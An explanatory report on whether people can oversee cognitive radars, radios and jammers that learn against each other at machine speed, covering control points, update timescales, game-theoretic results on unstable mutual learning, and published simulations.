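# Human oversight of learning systems that adapt against each other at machine speed

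## What are cognitive radios, radars and jammers, and where can people control them?

A cognitive radio senses the signals around it, chooses its own transmission settings and, in the full sense of the term, learns from the results. Cognitive radars apply the same idea to locating objects by their echoes, and cognitive jammers apply it to interfering with an opponent's radio or radar. Armed forces call the use of such systems to attack, protect or monitor use of the radio spectrum against an opponent cognitive electronic warfare. The technology also has civilian uses, such as sharing crowded frequencies and dealing with drones near airports.

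These systems can change what they transmit in a millisecond or less, far too fast for an operator to review each change. Oversight becomes harder under mutual learning, when the opponent's equipment also learns and each side keeps changing the problem the other is solving. How much human oversight can still achieve then depends on the available control points, the places in a system's life or operation where people, or a mechanism they have set, can limit, check, stop or reverse what it does.

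### Radio links, radars and jammers

In a radio link, a transmitter puts information onto a wave of a chosen frequency, and a receiver tuned to that frequency recovers it. A radar sends out a pulse and works out the distance to an object from the time its echo takes to return, which is about two thirds of a millisecond for an aircraft 100 kilometres away. A jammer aimed at a radio link tries to overpower the transmission at the receiver, while a jammer aimed at a radar tries to drown out or fake the echo. A fairly weak jammer can interfere with a powerful radar because the radar's signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while the jammer's signal makes the trip only once.

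Engineers measure the outcome with the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the power of the wanted signal divided by the combined power of interference and background noise. A jammer lowers the ratio by transmitting on its victim's frequency, and the victim raises it again by switching to another frequency.

*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a contest between a ten-kilowatt radar and a one-kilowatt jammer 100 kilometres away. The radar divides each pulse into four parts and picks one of three frequencies for each part, so it has 81 possible pulses. In one example, the jammer matches the radar's frequency in two of the four parts. The SINR is then 1.65 decibels, which means the echo has only about one and a half times the power of everything else the receiver picks up.

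For most of radar's history, hardware largely fixed the waveform, the shape and timing of the transmitted signal. Britain's Chain Home radar of 1938 sent 25 pulses a second, and its operators picked out the echoes by eye. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes identifying enemy radars in the following decades as largely "a memory game". A receiver measured a few properties, such as frequency and pulse length, and people or computers compared them with a library of known radars.

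Software-defined radio undermined that method. It lets software control signal properties that used to be built into the circuits, so one transmitter can produce many waveforms and even change them on every pulse. These can include waveforms that nobody has transmitted before, which no library can list.

### The cognition loop

Karen Haigh, co-author of a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare, defines a cognitive system in *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) as one that understands and predicts its electromagnetic surroundings, makes goal-directed decisions to improve its performance, and learns from its own actions. It does this "at mission-relevant timescales with minimal human supervision". Light supervision is therefore part of the design goal, and adding more oversight conflicts with it.

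The system works in a loop of four steps, starting with sensing. A cognitive radar measures what arrives at its antenna, separates the echo from interference and noise, and estimates which other transmitters are active. Haigh also counts spotting anomalies and inferring an opponent's intent as part of sensing.

The system then decides what to transmit next. It may be able to change settings such as frequency, power, pulse shape and beam direction; Haigh puts the number of these settings at more than a thousand per transceiver. The system's strategy is the rule that turns what it has sensed into a choice. Strategies often give each option a probability and choose at random, because an opponent can easily jam a radar whose next transmission is predictable.

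The third step is to act, which here means to transmit. Transmitting also reveals information, since the opponent detects the signal and may respond to it.

Finally, the system learns by comparing the effect it expected with the effect it observed and changing its strategy. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. People choose the reward, and the system searches for behaviour that increases it. For example, a radar's reward might rise with the SINR.

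The radar simulated by Liu and colleagues shows how small and quick one learning step can be. Their method is a close relative of reinforcement learning and uses a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost is 0 when the SINR is high enough to make detection very likely, and approaches 1 as jamming drowns the echo. After each pulse the radar updates the probability of every option by the rule

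new weight = old probability × e^(−η × cost)

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The symbol η is the learning rate, which sets how far one new result moves the strategy.

Suppose, in a simpler case, that a radar has two frequencies, starts with a probability of one half for each, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. A jammer always jams the first frequency, so the radar records a loss of 1 whenever it uses the first and 0 whenever it uses the second. One update lowers the probability of the first from 50 to about 47.5 per cent. After fifty updates it is below 1 per cent. The simulated radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, so at one update per pulse this would take a twentieth of a second.

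This example assumes that the radar knows how well the option it did not use would have performed. Ordinarily it would not, because an echo shows only how well the transmitted pulse performed. In Liu and colleagues' method, the radar identifies the frequencies that the jammer used and calculates how every alternative pulse would have performed, so one observation can shift all 81 probabilities at once.

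Learning a good strategy takes many steps. Against a jammer that picked its frequencies with fixed probabilities, the best method tested needed about 10,000 pulses, or ten seconds, to bring its average regret below a thousandth. Regret measures how much worse a learner did than the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. A deep Q-network, a widely used reinforcement learning method, was far behind at that point and improved only slowly over a million pulses, or nearly seventeen minutes. An operator cannot judge individual steps, but the overall strategy may change slowly enough for a person to see, at least while the opponent's habits stay fixed.

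### Adaptation and in-mission learning

Many systems that work at machine speed adapt without learning. Adaptation is any change in behaviour in response to the surroundings, even if the system only chooses among responses that engineers fixed in advance. In-mission learning occurs when the rule the system uses to choose changes during use. A radar that always moves to channel B when it detects jamming on channel A is adapting. If the results of those moves change the rule, so that the radar later prefers channel C, it is learning.

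The field has long distinguished adaptive systems from cognitive ones. In C4ISRNet's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016), Werner Dahm, then chair of the US Air Force's scientific advisory board, called cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail". He said a truly cognitive system would enter an area knowing nothing about the opponent's equipment, try a few waveforms, observe the reaction and quickly find a technique that works. He thought simpler adaptive systems were much more attainable and surprisingly useful. Vedula and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that cognitive systems, unlike adaptive ones, can retrain or learn during use.

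Companies use these terms more loosely. BAE Systems' *What is autonomy-enabled EW* gives "learning-enabled EW" as another name for equipment that senses, decides and acts with "pre-specified capabilities" and without hands-on input from operators. That description fits a system that only adapts. Because a product's name often doesn't make the distinction clear, readers have to ask what changes during the mission.

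Whether a system learns matters more for oversight than how fast it reacts. Engineers can in principle list the responses of a purely adaptive system before a mission, however quickly it later switches among them. A system that learns may end the mission following a rule that no person has examined, and it is hard to say whether anyone can test such a system beforehand.

Haigh describes a spectrum that runs from lookup tables to full cognition, and advises engineers to move along it in small steps. One of Haigh's designs trains a large neural network before the mission, freezes it, and retrains only a small final component during use, so most of the system stays as the engineers left it. Haigh also sees a risk in leaving out in-mission learning altogether: "Rare modes may be lethal before we have multiple observations." An opponent may keep a radar setting in reserve for war, and a system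 that has to wait for a training set could be destroyed before it gets one.

Systems can also learn between missions. *Lockheed Martin Advances Airborne AI for F-35 Combat ID* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, describes a test in which an AI model on an F-35 fighter identified the sources of radio signals for the pilot. Engineers labelled new signals after a flight, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* claims that machine learning has cut updates to the Aegis naval combat system from months to days or hours. A delay of hours suggests updates between engagements rather than learning within one, although the company writes of a system that can "learn and adapt". Learning between missions allows a person to inspect each new version before it goes into use.

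### From months to nanoseconds

Reprogramming threat libraries is the slowest of the relevant processes. A military aircraft carries a mission data file that lists known threats, their characteristics and the prepared responses. When an opponent's radar changes, people have to detect the change, work out its impact, write a new file and load it onto the aircraft.

Settings fixed before a mission have long caused trouble. The War Zone's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* describes the Shrike, a Vietnam War missile that homed in on radars. Its seeker came preset for particular frequency bands, so the US Navy ended up with ten variants, and aircraft carried a mixture in the hope of having the right one.

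Vedula and colleagues interviewed the people who do the reprogramming and estimated how long each stage took. Analyzing a new signal took one to four days on average. Writing a new mission data file normally took about six months, or up to a week in an emergency if the necessary intelligence was available. Testing an update took another six to twelve months, depending on the aircraft, and loading it took about three days.

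The US Air Force has since tried to shorten the process. In Breaking Defense (2023), Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of the wing responsible, called quarterly updates for F-15 and B-52 aircraft "not good enough" and set a target of three hours. In that time, a front-line unit must send back the data it has collected, experts and algorithms must analyse the threat and find a response, and the wing must produce new files in several formats. Losey's *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (2024) reports that Koslov said in a webcast a year later that more than half of the 70 systems the wing maintains met the target. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) gives a more cautious account. It says updates are now needed within days or even hours, compared with weeks to months in the Cold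 War, and quotes Koslov's successor as saying the wing has halved the time in some cases.

The commanders' figures seem hard to reconcile with RAND's, probably partly because Koslov counts from when a unit has the data, whereas RAND's estimates also include searching for the signal and formal testing. RAND's research also dates from 2021, before most of the wing's reforms.

Even three hours would be too slow against the most advanced threats. Vedula and colleagues conclude that reprogramming against these threats must take seconds to minutes, and they propose cognitive electronic warfare to achieve this. The analysts who now write and check each file would have no time to do so at that speed.

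An operator watching a live system responds much faster than a reprogramming centre. Noticing an alert, understanding it and pressing a control takes on the order of seconds, depending on the task. The equipment is several orders of magnitude faster than the operator.

| Process | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer detects a radar's frequency | Tens of nanoseconds | Liu and colleagues |
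| Radar transmits one part of a pulse | 3 microseconds | Simulation by Liu and colleagues |
| Radar sends its next pulse and can update its strategy | 1 millisecond | Simulation by Liu and colleagues |
| Operator notices, judges and acts | Seconds | Rough estimate |
| Radar settles on a good strategy against a jammer with fixed habits | About 10 seconds | Best method of Liu and colleagues, in simulation |
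| Wing updates a threat library urgently | 3 hours | US Air Force target, in Losey |
| Older schedule of library updates | 3 months | Koslov, in Breaking Defense |

An operator who takes five seconds to respond lets 5,000 pulses go by at the simulated rate. For real equipment, Haigh reports that planning and management take "minutes-to-days", sensing and responding take "seconds or faster", and individual decisions take milliseconds or less.

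### What is publicly known about real systems

Armed forces keep most of the evidence about these systems secret. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on cognitive radars, uses simulated signals because real engagement data are classified. Much of the published research on learning radars and jammers has the same limitation, so outsiders cannot check how closely its models resemble fielded equipment.

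The United States has funded work on the subject since at least 2010, when its defence research agency, DARPA, began a project on jammers that would learn to counter unfamiliar radio links. DARPA began another in 2012 on countering programmable radars with unknown behaviour. At the time of RAND's research in 2021, nobody had fielded the algorithms or trained them on substantial real-world data. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* reported in 2018 that the US Navy hoped to bring machine learning to its Growler jamming aircraft by around 2025. In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* reported that some cognitive tools were out for testing and evaluation, but full operational use had not begun. HigherGov's *Cognitive Electromagnetic Warfare* lists a new US Air Force programme at the development and demonstration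 stage, with a request of $44.3 million for fiscal 2026.

The manufacturer L3Harris (2026) announced in July that uncrewed aircraft had detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats on a live test range without human intervention. It said the aircraft characterised unknown threats, shared the data and sent the aircraft behind them along a safe route. If the account is accurate, this was adaptation at machine speed outside a simulator. But the company does not claim that the aircraft changed their decision rules in flight, or that the threats were learning too.

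No open source found so far documents a case, in combat or on a test range, in which both sides' systems learned while in use. Given the secrecy around these systems, this is weak evidence that none has occurred. Without a documented case, public claims about mutual learning rest on theory, simulation, or experience in which at most one side's system was learning.

### Human positions and control points

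Discussions of oversight usually place the human in one of three positions. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, no one can approve or interrupt the system's actions during the operation, so people influence it only through what they decided beforehand.

One system can combine all three arrangements. A commander may have to approve the start of jamming, and an operator may then monitor it and be able to switch it off, while nobody approves the individual pulses. Describing such a jammer only as "human on the loop" omits important information about which decisions each person can affect and how quickly. IEEE AESS's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid* predicts that people will move to higher-level functions rather than disappear, and argues that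 the need for highly skilled staff may even grow. That is plausible, but people in higher-level roles have real control only if their decisions can change what the machine transmits.

Five control points could provide that connection:

- Testing before use. Engineers examine the system before anyone switches it on and, if it will go on learning, examine how it learns.
- Limits on each transmission. A policy reasoner, a component separate from the one that learns, approves or refuses every transmission the radio proposes, by rules that people have written. It sits between the decision and the act.
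- Monitoring and intervention. A run-time monitor checks the working system against a written specification and reports violations, and an operator or an automatic mechanism can then stop it.
- Control of the learning itself. People can slow the learning down, freeze it or restore an earlier strategy, while the system goes on sensing and transmitting.
- Rules of authority. Commanders and governments settle who may activate a system, where, for how long and for what purpose, and opponents may agree on limits that bind both.

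No person can operate any of these within a millisecond. A policy reasoner or a monitor with an automatic cut-off can, but only by applying rules that someone wrote before the engagement, possibly for an opponent whose behavior has since changed.

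## What happens when both sides learn at once?

Whether learning systems settle into stable behaviour depends mainly on whether they have a common interest. Radios that try to avoid interfering with each other usually reach an arrangement that none of them has reason to change, and engineers can sometimes prove in advance that they will. A radar and a jammer have opposite interests, and under the standard learning rules their strategies cycle with growing swings, even while averages over many rounds look steady.

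### Radios with a common interest

Even without an adversary, a radio that changes frequency to escape interference may create interference for its neighbour, which then changes frequency too. James Neel warned in his doctoral dissertation, *Analysis and Design of Cognitive Radio Networks and Distributed Radio Resource Management* (2006), that because of this interaction, a desirable algorithm can cause "catastrophic failures" once a whole network runs it.

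Game theorists describe such a situation by listing the players, each player's options, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Most games of interest have at least one equilibrium, but radios that start elsewhere may never reach it. *Game Models for Cognitive Radio Algorithm Analysis* (Neel, Reed and Gilles, 2004) describes kinds of games in which selfish adjustments do lead to an equilibrium.

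The most useful kind is the potential game, which has a single function V, the potential, that depends on all the players' choices. When one player alone changes its choice, V changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In a weaker version, V only has to change in the same direction as the payoff.

Suppose three radios share two channels, and each loses one point for every other radio on its channel. Let V be minus the number of pairs of radios that share a channel. With all three on channel 1, there are three such pairs, so V is −3. If one radio moves to channel 2, its loss falls from two points to none and the number of pairs falls from three to one, so its payoff and V both rise by two. The radios have now settled, because neither of the two left on channel 1 can gain by moving to channel 2, where it would still share a channel with one other radio.

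The same argument works for any potential game with a finite number of options. Every selfish improvement raises V, and V can take only finitely many values, so the improvements must eventually stop, leaving the radios at an equilibrium. An engineer can establish this before switching the radios on, without predicting the order in which they will move.

The guarantee assumes that radios move one at a time. If two radios on the same channel switch at the same moment, they will meet again on the other channel, and can keep doing so. Neel and colleagues also point out that their basic model suits radios that adapt but not radios that learn, since learning can change the options and goals that define the game. A stable outcome may also be a bad one. In one of their examples, every radio raises its power to improve its own signal, until all of them transmit at maximum power. This shortens battery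 life, reduces the network's capacity and leaves the farthest radio with a much worse link than the nearest.

More recent experiments suggest that radios with a common interest can settle even when they learn. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026), up to five cognitive radars learned simultaneously in a 100-megahertz band, with both recorded and simulated radio traffic. Each radar sent a pulse about every 205 microseconds and could not communicate with the others. Each radar's reward rose with the bandwidth it used without collisions, and fell when it interfered with others or changed its own signal abruptly.

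Elliott and colleagues ran three radars that learned at the same time, using three different learning methods, and all three learned to avoid each other. Performance levelled off after roughly 8,000 batches of pulses for two of the methods and after 25,000 to 30,000 for the third. However, each radar lost reward by interfering with the others, and the study did not test a jammer, which gains reward by interfering.

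### A contest with no resting point

Suppose a radar and a jammer each pick one of two channels every round. The jammer wins if it picks the radar's channel, and otherwise the radar wins. The winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss.

If both start on channel 1, the radar loses, so it moves to channel 2. The jammer is now losing and follows it. The radar goes back to channel 1, the jammer follows again, and both are where they started. Each of these four moves raised the payoff of the side that made it. A potential function would therefore have to rise four times and end at its original value, which is impossible. The contest is therefore not a potential game, so the argument that selfish improvements must eventually stop does not apply.

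Neel and colleagues show that radios with a common interest can get stuck in the same loop. In their example, two radios have three options each, and both do best if they both choose their third option. The payoffs for the first two options are the same as in the radar and jammer contest, so if the radios begin there and always make the smallest change that helps, they can cycle through those options forever, even though one larger change would get them out. The radar and the jammer have no such way out, because every outcome that is good for one is bad for the other.

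The contest does have an equilibrium if the players choose at random. If either the radar or the jammer picks each channel half the time, the other wins half the rounds whatever it does. The only equilibrium is for both to play this way, since neither can then gain by changing its own strategy and any other pair of strategies gives at least one side a reason to change. But two learning systems may not find this equilibrium, or stay there if they do.

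### The two-channel contest step by step

Suppose both sides use multiplicative weights, the learning rule from the previous section's example, with the same learning rate η. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that each side learns each channel's average payoff, given the other side's current probabilities. If the jammer jams channel 1 in 60 per cent of rounds, the radar averages −0.2 on channel 1 and +0.2 on channel 2.

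It helps to replace probabilities with log-odds. If the radar uses channel 1 with probability x, its log-odds are u = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is zero at 50/50 and positive when it favours channel 1. Let v be the same quantity for the jammer. In each round, multiplicative weights adds η times the difference between the two channels' payoffs, which gives

new u = u − 2η tanh(v/2)

new v = v + 2η tanh(u/2)

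The function tanh nearly equals its input close to zero and levels off at 1 or −1 further out. Near the equilibrium, u therefore changes by about −ηv each round and v by about +ηu. The radar moves away from the channel the jammer favours, and the jammer moves towards the channel the radar favours.

On a graph of u against v, each step is at right angles to the line from the centre to the current point. The point therefore moves around the centre, but because each step is straight, it also ends up slightly further out. By Pythagoras' theorem, its distance from the centre grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per round. The point turns by about η radians per round, so a full circle takes about 2π/η rounds, during which the distance grows by a factor of about exp(πη).

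With a learning rate of 0.1, each cycle takes 63 rounds and the swings grow by 37 per cent over that time. The table shows one cycle, starting with the radar slightly favouring channel 1.

| Point in the cycle | Radar's use of channel 1 | Jammer's use of channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 61% |
| One half | 38% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 37% |
| End | 64% | 50% |

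The radar that Liu and colleagues simulated sends 1,000 pulses a second. At one round per pulse, the exact rule gives between 35 and 40 cycles in the ten seconds an operator might spend reviewing the situation. The approximation's 63-round cycle would repeat 159 times in that period, but the approximation holds only near 50/50. Further from 50/50, tanh levels off, so the log-odds change by at most 0.2 a round and each cycle takes longer.

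By then the swings are extreme. A cycle lasts a little over half a second, and for most of it each side picks one channel almost every time. The jammer stays on the radar's channel for about 0.14 seconds and blocks nearly everything. The radar then switches and operates almost freely for about 0.14 seconds before the jammer follows. An operator who saw only the ten-second average would see the radar lose about half its rounds, as it would at equilibrium.

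### What the chaos theorem proves

In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, Cheung and Piliouras (2019) proved a more general result for two players who use multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate in a zero-sum game. The result covers games with any finite number of options, unless both players have an option that is best whatever the other does.

Cheung and Piliouras follow a small cloud of starting points, rather than a single one, through payoff space, where the coordinates are the total payoffs that each option would have earned so far. As the players learn, the cloud's volume grows by at least a fixed percentage every round, and therefore exponentially. Starting points that were almost identical can end up far apart. Mathematicians call this sensitivity Lyapunov chaos. Weather is a familiar example, since a tiny difference today can lead to a very different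 forecast.

Lyapunov time measures how quickly this happens, as the time a very small gap between two starting states takes to double. Cheung and Piliouras prove that it is at most of the order of 1/η² rounds. In the two-channel example, near 50/50, a gap doubles in about 1.39/η² rounds. At a learning rate η of 0.1, that is about 139 rounds, or a seventh of a second at 1,000 rounds a second. At a learning rate of 0.01, it is about 14 seconds. This difference matters for how far ahead an operator could forecast and for whether slower learning is a useful control.

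The theorem's main version requires a very small learning rate, at most 1/512 when each side has two options, so it does not cover a rate of 0.1. But Cheung and Piliouras treat two-option games separately and show by direct calculation that volume still grows throughout payoff space in contests like this one.

A more important condition is that the exponential growth lasts only while both sides keep using all their options with some minimum probability. Learning tends to push them out of that region. In the two-channel example, if x and y are the probabilities with which the radar and the jammer use channel 1, the area of the cloud grows each round by a factor of

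1 + 16η² x(1 − x) y(1 − y)

With a learning rate of 0.1, this is 1 per cent a round at 50/50, but only 0.04 per cent when the radar's probability reaches 99 per cent. So the explosive phase is short here, and what follows is better described as wide, slowing swings than as chaos.

The result still holds if the two sides use different learning rates, reduce those rates slowly, or choose different algorithms from a broad family that includes multiplicative weights. Equipment that uses algorithms outside that family could behave differently, and there is little public information about which algorithms real radars and jammers use.

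Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that, for almost any smooth dynamical system, people can construct a game in which the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights imitates that system as closely as they like. Their example reproduces the Lorenz system, the equations behind the phrase "butterfly effect". The games were built for the proof and do not model electronic warfare, so they are not evidence that a radar and a jammer would behave this way. But the result makes it very unlikely that anyone will find a simple general description of how learning systems interact.

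### Why averages can look calm

For decades, the standard result about learning in zero-sum games was that average behaviour converges to equilibrium. That result is correct and consistent with the chaos theorem, though much more reassuring.

A learner's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. Multiplicative weights, with a suitably chosen learning rate, keeps average regret per round low against any opponent, including one that learns. If a radar and a jammer both finish with an average regret of at most 0.05, neither could have done more than 0.05 a round better by using any fixed strategy against what the other actually did. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, if both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than 0.1 a round by switching. The average strategies are therefore close to an equilibrium, even if neither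 side played anything like them in any single round.

In the two-channel contest, the point keeps circling the centre, so its average position is close to the centre even though the point is hardly ever there. Andrade and colleagues' version of the Lorenz system also has vanishing average regret, so a learner can meet the usual standard of good performance while behaving chaotically.

Anyone who monitors a system by its averages can miss important differences in its behavior. Jamming every other radar pulse blocks half the pulses, as does alternating a seventh of a second of continuous jamming with an equal pause. The continuous jamming is probably more likely to make the radar lose its target.

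Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound for the radar that works out how all 81 possible pulses would have performed. If small errors in its estimates of signal power are ignored, its total regret after N pulses is at most

2 √(N × ln 81)

With loss measured from 0 to 1, this comes to an average of 0.13 a pulse after one second and 0.04 after ten. The bound does not depend on the jammer's strategy, so it would still hold against a jammer that learns. But it compares the radar only with fixed strategies, and assumes the jammer would have made the same moves against each of them. A jammer that learns would have responded differently if the radar had acted differently, so low regret does not show that the radar chose the best strategy against it.

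### Algorithms that do converge

Researchers have developed modified learning rules whose strategies themselves approach equilibrium, not only their averages. Cheung and Piliouras mention several, including an optimistic version of multiplicative weights that Daskalakis and Panageas studied. An ordinary learner reacts to the opponent's latest behaviour, while an optimistic learner also accounts for the trend by counting the latest payoffs twice and subtracting the previous ones. Another approach, the extra-gradient method, takes a trial step and then uses the payoffs there to take the real step from the original position.

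In the two-channel contest, optimism reverses the spiral if both sides use it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings near 50/50 shrink by about 27 per cent a cycle instead of growing by 37 per cent. If the radar uses optimism and the jammer uses the ordinary rule, the swings grow by about 0.3 per cent a cycle. One side can therefore stop most of the growth, but with the standard form of optimism, play converges only if both sides use it.

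A radar could also give the trend more weight than the standard rule does. Doubling that weight would shrink the swings by about 27 per cent a cycle, even against an ordinary jammer. These figures come from the near-equilibrium approximation for one small game in which each side knows the other's exact probabilities. They do not show that the method would work against a jammer with a different rule, and an opponent could change its rule once it notices the swings shrinking.

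An even simpler option for the radar here is to use each channel half the time and stop learning. Every choice then works equally well for the jammer, so it has nothing to learn. This requires knowing the equilibrium, which is easy with two identical channels but hard for a system with hundreds of settings and an opponent whose capabilities are uncertain. The radar also gives up any chance of exploiting a jammer that plays badly.

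Convergence does not always mean success. Cheung and Piliouras note that in more complicated problems, optimistic methods can settle at points that are not equilibria.

### Simulations with one learner

The theory makes strong assumptions, so evidence from more realistic contests would be useful. Many simulations of "intelligent" jamming provide little of it, because only one side learns.

Liu and colleagues' April 2026 study is one of these. In its harder tests, the jammer changes frequencies constantly but follows a fixed rule based on the radar's last two pulses. The most successful radar algorithm estimates that rule and learns a separate strategy for each recent history. It needed about 1,200 pulses to hold the SINR at 3 decibels against a predictable rule, and 2,200 against one with a random element. The deep Q-network needed 200,000 pulses (about three minutes) and 1.2 million (about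 twenty minutes), respectively.

The researchers also prove a stricter regret bound for this algorithm, which compares its choices with the best choice on every pulse. The bound grows with the number of possible histories. There are 6,561 histories even if each consists only of the radar's own last two pulses, and the bound is not useful until about 115,000 pulses have passed, or nearly two minutes. The simulated radar did far better than its guarantee. But both the guarantee and the method depend on the jammer's rule staying the same, which would no longer be true if the jammer learned.

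In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) simulate a learning radio against a jammer that listens for a signal before transmitting. The jammer adapts but does not learn. It becomes less sensitive after jamming and more sensitive after not jamming, and when there are several channels, it moves between them with fixed probabilities.

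The radio trained for 20,000 episodes of 200 steps each. Every 5,000 episodes, the researchers changed how strongly the jammer received the radio's signal. When reception improved, the jammer blocked many more transmissions at first, but within a few episodes the radio learned to lower its power and escape detection again. In the single-channel version, the learning radio earned a total reward of about 36,600, compared with 430 for a radio that always used full power.

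This is good evidence that a learner can recover from a sudden change. But after each change, conditions stayed the same for a million steps. A jammer that was also learning would probably give the radio less time to adapt.

### Simulations with two learners

In Perin and Badia's *Static and dynamic jamming games over wireless channels with mobile strategic players*, both sides learn. A receiver and a jammer move among nine positions on a line, between 10 and 50 metres from a wireless access point. The receiver does best close to the access point and far from the jammer. Both players use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation, and they play 1.5 million rounds.

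When each side could see where the other was, the receiver's average payoff levelled off about halfway through. When positions were hidden, the payoff oscillated as each side adapted to the other. Hiding positions made the contest less stable but gave the receiver its best results, because the jammer could no longer follow it closely.

The evidence of stability is weaker than it looks. Perin and Badia averaged the payoffs over 5,000 rounds before plotting them, which would hide any shorter cycles. They also reduced the share of random actions to 1 per cent during training, which by itself tends to make behaviour steadier. Even the settled strategies involved constant movement. In the turn-based version, the receiver kept moving between the two positions nearest the access point, with the jammer always one step behind.

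The study's most useful comparison for oversight may be between a jammer that learned and one that simply moved towards the receiver. Using neural networks, the receiver earned an average payoff of 0.06 against the learning jammer and 0.18 against the simple one. When both sides could move two positions at a time, the payoffs were 0.12 and 0.67. Anyone who had tested the receiver only against the simple jammer would have overestimated its performance against the learning one by a factor of between three and nearly six.

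*Intelligent cognitive radio jamming* (2014) describes an earlier contest between two learners, a transmitter and a jammer, with up to four channels and three power levels. The researchers ran each of the main simulations 100 times, for 10,000 steps each time. In one learning method, fictitious play, each side counts the opponent's past choices and picks the best response to those frequencies. In the other, each side uses only its own past payoffs.

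When both sides used fictitious play, their payoffs came close to those at equilibrium. Theory did not guarantee this, because changing frequency and using more power carry penalties that make the game non-zero-sum. These payoffs are averages over 100 runs, so play could still have varied a great deal from one step to the next.

In the same study, learning also went wrong in a less dramatic way than chaos. When both sides always chose the option with the best average result, each quickly found a good response and kept using it even after the opponent had countered it. The option's average was slow to fall, and losses built up in the meantime. The researchers' remedy was to choose at random, with better options more likely to be picked.

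### Noise, partial feedback and short engagements

In the two-channel example, the spiral arose when both sides learned from exact averages. Real systems pick one option at a time and see noisy results. One might expect this randomness to blur the cycles and keep both sides near the middle.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that randomly drawn choices do not have this effect, and that strategies still move away from equilibrium on average. The randomness even removes one of the few stable cases. If both sides start at exactly 50/50, they stay there when they learn from exact averages, but not when they learn from random draws. In the long run, each side spends almost all its time nearly certain to choose a single option, which is the opposite of what a radar is meant to achieve by randomising.

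Bailey and colleagues assume, however, that each side finds out how all its options would have performed. A radar that cannot identify the jammer's frequencies learns only about the pulse it sent. It can correct for this by giving more weight to results from options it rarely uses, but the corrected estimates are very noisy. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, a radar with this limited feedback needed about 9,000 pulses to hold 3 decibels against a jammer with fixed habits, compared with 1,500 for the radar that could evaluate every option. Neither the chaos theorem nor Bailey and colleagues' result covers two learners with feedback this poor, whose behaviour might be calmer, or just slower and more erratic.

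Partial feedback may also affect the two sides differently. In *Intelligent cognitive radio jamming*, the jammer did much better when it could observe the transmitter's choices, even with errors, than when it received only its own payoffs. Observing the jammer made little difference to the transmitter, apparently because the transmitter's best strategy was already close to random. If only one side can observe the other well, the contest may resemble one with a single learner for quite a while.

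Finally, most of the theorems describe long-run behaviour, but engagements last a limited time. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on how many learning steps fit into an engagement and how large each step is. In the two-channel contest at 1,000 rounds a second, starting with the radar at 60 per cent, a learning rate of 0.1 produces swings beyond 90 per cent in about half a second. With a learning rate of 0.01, they reach only about 66 per cent after ten seconds. A short engagement could end before anyone noticed that the system was unstable.

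Many real devices also take far longer per step than the simulated radar. *Intelligent cognitive radio jamming* measured two handheld military radios and found that each sensing cycle took about 1.3 seconds and changing frequency took another 0.3. At one step per sensing cycle, the paper's 10,000-step contest would last more than three and a half hours, but the radios' batteries lasted two hours at most. Perin and Badia's players would need over two weeks to complete 1.5 million rounds, even if they could move five metres every second. Systems like these would have to do most of their learning before a mission, against simulated opponents. Only faster equipment, such as radars, could go through many cycles of mutual learning in a single engagement.

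## Can operators predict what their own system will do next?

When both sides learn, an operator can rarely predict a system's individual actions more than a moment ahead. Average performance is easier to predict, and the limits of the system's behaviour are the easiest, provided something enforces them. Individual actions are hard to predict partly by design, because a jammer could exploit any pattern visible from outside. Operators who can inspect the system's internals know things the opponent doesn't, but this helps them explain past behaviour much more than predict future behaviour.

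### Next actions, averages and outer bounds

The radar simulated by Liu and colleagues picks each pulse at random from 81 options, with probabilities set by its strategy. Even an operator who knows that strategy exactly can know only how likely each pulse is to come next. The probabilities for later pulses also depend on what the jammer does in the meantime. If the jammer is learning too, even a tiny uncertainty about the starting point can grow exponentially, as Cheung and Piliouras proved.

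A system's average performance is easier to predict than its next action, because some learning methods guarantee low regret whatever the opponent does, meaning that on average they do almost as well as the best fixed strategy would have. But the best fixed strategy may itself do badly. Liu and colleagues tested two algorithms against a jammer that kept changing its strategy, and neither achieved a high signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, even though both have regret guarantees that cover such a jammer.

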